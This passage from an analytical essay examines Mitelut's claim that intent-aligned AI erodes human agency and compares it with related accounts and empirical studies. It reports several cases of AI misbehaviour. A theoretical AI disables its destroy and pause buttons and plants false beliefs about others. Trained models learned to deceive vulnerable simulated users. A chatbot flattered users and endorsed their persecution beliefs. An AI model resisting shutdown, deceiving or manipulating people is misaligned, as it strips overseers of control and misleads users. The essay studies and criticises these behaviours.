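An AI that guards everyone's options might also be of little use. When it books the last table at a restaurant, someone else can't have it. Under the repaired formula, with its penalty of ten, the user would have to gain more than eleven times what the stranger lost. A lower penalty, or an exemption for small and ordinary losses, would make the AI more helpful, but Mitelut fears the effect of a great many such losses.

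The theoretical results are more encouraging on this point. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would eventually carry out orders, because people who can't get their orders carried out have little power. It would first ask for confirmation if it thought the order might be a mistake. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time and delay matters slightly, the best policy is to ask once. The AI would also avoid offering very long menus, since people choose badly from them.

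A harder objection is that people may want to give up some of their agency. They take vows, sign long contracts and let others manage their money, and a life without any such commitments would be worse. The preprint adds approval and agency together, which allows for this in principle because strong approval can outweigh a loss of agency. But Mitelut distrusts approval when an AI may have shaped it, and an AI that did the same might refuse a sincere request.

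An AI could often do what the person asks while keeping the decision reversible. For example, it could take over someone's investments but make it easy for them to resume control, and remind them each year how to do so. That doesn't work for commitments that are valuable because they can't be undone. For those, a waiting period and a second confirmation seem better than a veto, because they give a passing influence time to fade and still leave the decision to the person, though they would do little about an influence that had lasted for years.

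### Would a guardian of agency dominate people?

Pettit's account of freedom raises a problem for the preprint that the formula cannot capture. If an AI can block people's choices whenever it judges that their agency is at risk, and they can neither overrule it nor check its judgement, it resembles the kind master. Even if it never misused this power and left people with more options than before, they would still be unfree on Pettit's view.

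However, Pettit doesn't count all interference as domination. A person who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, and can ask for it back with a day's notice, remains in charge. An AI that only warns people about lost options, or that people can overrule and replace, doesn't necessarily dominate them either. But Mitelut assigns these evaluations to AI because he thinks people's judgement is open to manipulation. The worse their judgement is, the less their power to overrule the AI protects them, and the stronger the case for an AI they can't overrule.

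Heitzig and Potham illustrate where this can lead with an AI that can disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. In most cases it keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive people of its help. It may disable the pause button too if people depend on the AI heavily enough. The AI counts being able to destroy it as only one of many goals people might have. Pettit would presumably treat that ability differently, since people's control over the AI is what makes their other options secure.

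Their AI might also give people false beliefs about one another when this helped them reach their goals. In a drought, for example, it could tell each household that all the others were saving water. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the AI would do this only when it increased human power as they measure it. They suggest penalising the AI for misleading people about how others will behave. To reduce people's dependence on the AI, they also suggest making it plan for the possibility that it fails. Both would help, but designers could also guarantee people's power to switch the AI off, instead of letting the AI weigh that power against other gains. The AI could then evaluate people's agency and report its findings, and people would make the decisions.

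### The case for stopping safety research

In May 2024, about two months before he presented the ICML paper, Mitelut briefly argued on LessWrong for stopping AI safety research. He said that safety researchers are still solving easy problems, that companies get the results for free, and that the results help them develop more capable AI faster. He wrote that fixing the failures people can see will push the remaining ones beyond what anyone can understand or anticipate.

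This position can be reconciled with the new field of safety research Mitelut had just proposed if his target is work that makes current AI systems more reliable and easier to sell. By his argument, an AI that follows intent more faithfully wins more users and gains more influence over them, while the threat to their agency remains. One commenter read the post as an argument against popular lines of research such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and resistance to misuse, but not against less well-funded approaches. Mitelut replied that a one-minute post couldn't capture all the nuance and that he mainly hoped to start a discussion.

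Another commenter objected that the research directions in Mitelut's paper fall well within normal safety research. The objection is fair for the work on how AI systems represent agency, which is a form of interpretability. It is less persuasive for benevolent games or algorithms for human rights, which have less obvious commercial uses.

Another commenter in the thread tried to estimate the harm from continuing safety work. The commenter reckoned that more than ten times as many people were then working to make AI more capable as to make it safe. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work and was equally good at it, progress would speed up by less than 10%, and the accidental help from safety work is presumably smaller. Stopping safety work would sacrifice all its benefits to avoid a modest acceleration. The estimate is a good reply to the claim about speed, but it doesn't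 address Mitelut's concern that fixing visible failures makes the serious ones harder to find.

Agency research could have the same drawback. A company that learned how its model represents agency could use that knowledge to protect its customers' choices, or to keep customers feeling in control while their choices narrowed.

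## How the argument compares with other accounts of lost human control

Mitelut entered the 2023 preprint *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* in a contest on the future of AI held by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In the paper's forum summary, he told the judges that humanity will probably suffer an existential catastrophe if someone builds AGI. He blamed this on researchers who try to represent human values accurately but ignore how those values change.

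In one of the few comments on the summary, a reader suggested that cities, capitalism, religion and mass media already deplete people's agency. The comparison is useful because advertisers and broadcasters have shaped what people want for generations without leaving them with a single goal. Those influences compete with one another, so Mitelut's argument is strongest for an AI that is much more persuasive than they are, or for many AIs that push in the same direction.

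ICML accepted the shorter version in 2024 as a position paper, a category for arguments about the field. At least three later works cite one version or the other. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, list the preprint among several works that warn of people losing control as they delegate to AI. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) credits the ICML paper with the concept of agency loss and uses it to illustrate how complicated human-AI relations can be. Ghaznavi and Marioriyad (2025) name the paper as a direct inspiration for some of the content in *AI and Human Agency*, a slide presentation for a social event at the ICLR machine-learning conference. None of the three tests whether intent-aligned AI narrows people's goals.

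Three other accounts of lost control resemble Mitelut's. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who did much to popularize intent alignment, published *What failure looks like* in 2019. Carroll et al. presented their work on changing preferences at the same conference as Mitelut. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe institutions that stop needing people in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which does not cite Mitelut.

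| Account | Cause of the loss | Must the AI be misaligned? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitelut | AI simplifies what people want | No | AI that evaluates its effects on agency separately |
| Christiano | AI pursues what people can measure, or seeks influence | Yes | Better intent alignment |
| Carroll et al. | Training rewards AI for changing preferences | It depends which preferences count | Objectives that allow for change, with trade-offs |
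| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer depend on people | No | Monitoring, regulation and stronger democratic control |

### Christiano: getting what people can measure

In his 2024 exchange with Seth Herd, Mitelut listed Christiano's post among works similar to his own. He said the post was about AIs that slowly become impossible to stop or change because the economy relies on them.

Christiano's story has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and easily measured goals crowd out the rest. For example, a police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which can end in a sudden breakdown. Christiano presents both as possible outcomes if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, while Mitelut worries that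 human agency could erode even if they succeed.

The two accounts overlap when satisfaction is the measure. Suppose an AI raises a user's satisfaction by lowering their expectations. If the user would object on learning how the AI did it, the AI has failed to follow the user's intent, and Christiano's account is enough to explain the problem. Mitelut's account adds something only if the user learns exactly what happened and still approves.

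### Carroll et al.: which preferences should count

Carroll et al.'s formal model covers that case. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI making a series of choices. The standard model has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward for every step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. The reward represents what a person wants, and its formula never changes.

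Carroll et al. use a model in which the person's cognitive state, written θ, can change. This state covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world. The same action can therefore score well under one θ and badly under another.

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first theory scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Whenever the AI plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

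Carroll et al. also prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states and a change that can't be reversed. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. This supports Mitelut better than his own simulations, in which the programmers built in the nudge. But the preferences that yield the most reward need not be simpler. For example, an AI could gain by giving someone six new hobbies, if all six were easy to serve.

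Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait earns a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will favor it. Carroll et al. note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring planning further ahead.

They then compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
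|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those they had at the start | Can lock people in or make them unhappy later |
| Those they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Those they have at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows the AI to do nothing else |
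| Those they have now, with no thought for later steps | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set they could come to have | Often allows the AI to do nothing else |

The third rule is close to the preprint's simulation of an AI that keeps working from a person's initial values. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, this AI will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he recovers. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

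The last rule is Carroll et al.'s own proposal. It lets the AI influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, and no influence on Bob meets that condition.

Carroll et al. conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist. They examined eight rules using small invented examples, which does not prove that such a solution is impossible. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

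Agency preservation doesn't avoid the problem, even though it protects people's ability to choose without saying what they should choose. The preprint's formula adds up the values of people's goals, and those values have to come from someone's preferences at some point in time. The numbers alone aren't enough to determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's scores would also fit a person who dreads exercise and comes to love it after some coaching, and most people would welcome that influence.

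Mitelut allows designers to set the penalty for lost goals so high that no loss is acceptable. An AI under that rule could do very little for a gambler who wants to quit but still enjoys gambling, which is the same problem that Carroll et al.'s last rule has. The preprint partly addresses this by counting only goals that aim at well-being. That might exclude gambling, but designers would then have to decide which goals count, as in the seventh rule.

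This makes agency preservation harder to specify than Mitelut suggests, but not useless. An AI could still protect the options that nearly every version of a person would want to keep, such as leaving a job or reading opposing views.

### Gradual disempowerment: institutions that stop needing people

Carroll et al. and Mitelut both start with an AI's effect on the person it serves, while Kulveit et al. start with the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit et al. argue that these systems have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't work without human labour. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

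If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. Workers will then earn less and have less to spend, and a strike will no longer stop production. States that depend on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens, as is already the case in some states that depend on oil. All of this can happen even if each AI does exactly what its operator asks.

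A person can lose power in this way without changing their mind about anything. Someone who wants the same job, wage and vote as before may find the job gone and the vote less influential. In Mitelut's account, the person stops wanting the job, which may still be available.

The remedies differ for the same reason. An AI that counted its effects on everyone's agency would count the lost job, but a company could switch to a competitor's AI that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose oversight rules, taxes on AI revenue and international coordination, though they admit these would probably only delay the loss of human control. They also warn that fixing one institution can weaken another. For instance, a state that supports people who have lost their jobs gains economic power over them. None of these measures would stop an assistant from gradually narrowing its user's interests.

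In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose a bank's five-member loan committee decides by majority. If two members are AIs, every majority includes a human, but replacing one more human with an AI lets the AIs outvote the humans on everything. They also suggest that organizations check whether they could go back to human decision-making. Both checks test who actually has control, so they would work even if everyone on the committee felt fully involved.

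*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, since mass unemployment could lead voters or protesters to halt that progress. The objection applies less to Mitelut's argument, because satisfied people have little reason to protest. The two processes could also reinforce each other, if people who have come to want less put up less resistance when institutions stop needing them.

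### What researchers have measured

Sturgeon and colleagues tested how 25 language models behave in situations that matter for human agency. They tested six behaviours, using 500 simulated requests for each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the requests, and another OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers. Each answer started with ten points and lost points for specific faults. For example, an answer lost seven points if it gave a student the solution when the student had asked for guidance. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

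The value manipulation test is closest to Mitelut's concern. A simulated user has an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit, such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but averaged 25% on this test, while Meta's averaged 56%. An AI that steered millions of people this way could plausibly make their goals more alike. But each test was a single exchange with a simulated user, so it measured the model's behaviour and not anyone's feelings, approval or control.

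In another test, the user's intent conflicts directly with their agency. The user asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer, and the model scores well if it hands the decision back. Anthropic's models averaged 60% and xAI's 18%. This result fits the weaker claim in *Position* that following intent is not enough to protect agency. The delegation is also voluntary, and someone who asks for a decision after weeks of thought may lose very little by getting one.

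The results are mixed on whether better models do worse. Twelve of the older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while four of the newest tested scored between 62% and 81% on that measure. On keeping social boundaries, such as declining to act as a user's romantic partner, one Anthropic model from 2024 scored 94% and a 2025 successor scored 13%. All these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

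Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters was lower, at 0.32. People evidently disagree a good deal about what supports agency, which is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to optimize for it.

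In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could disempower the user. In some, Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people in the user's life, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

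Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or under 1,500 in the whole sample, but were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The low rate suggests that today's chatbots do not routinely take control from their users. It is less informative about a slow loss spread over hundreds of harmless conversations, which is what Mitelut fears most.

Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time, and that users rated conversations with more of it higher. The ratings support Mitelut's view that approval does not reliably protect agency, and training models on those ratings could make the problem worse. But the behaviour is mostly flattery and doing things for people, and the study didn't measure whether anyone ended up with fewer goals. The rise over time could also reflect changes in who uses Claude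 and what they ask for.

Feelings of control may be no better a guide than ratings. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) links people's use of AI to how much agency they think they gain from it. If people choose AI tools that make them feel in control, companies have a reason to create that feeling whether or not the control is real.

Experiments give firmer evidence that AI can change what people believe. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This supports the premise that AI's influence can outlast a conversation. It also shows that such influence can leave people better informed, and so better able to pursue their goals.

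Also in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. The models discovered on their own that manipulation improved their ratings, but nothing in the experiment shows that they would prefer users with simpler goals.

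The best evidence of narrowing comes from a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and enjoyable, but those stories were also more alike, much as Mitelut would expect. Participants were free to ignore the ideas, however, and Doshi and Hauser did not test whether the writers later wanted to write about fewer things.
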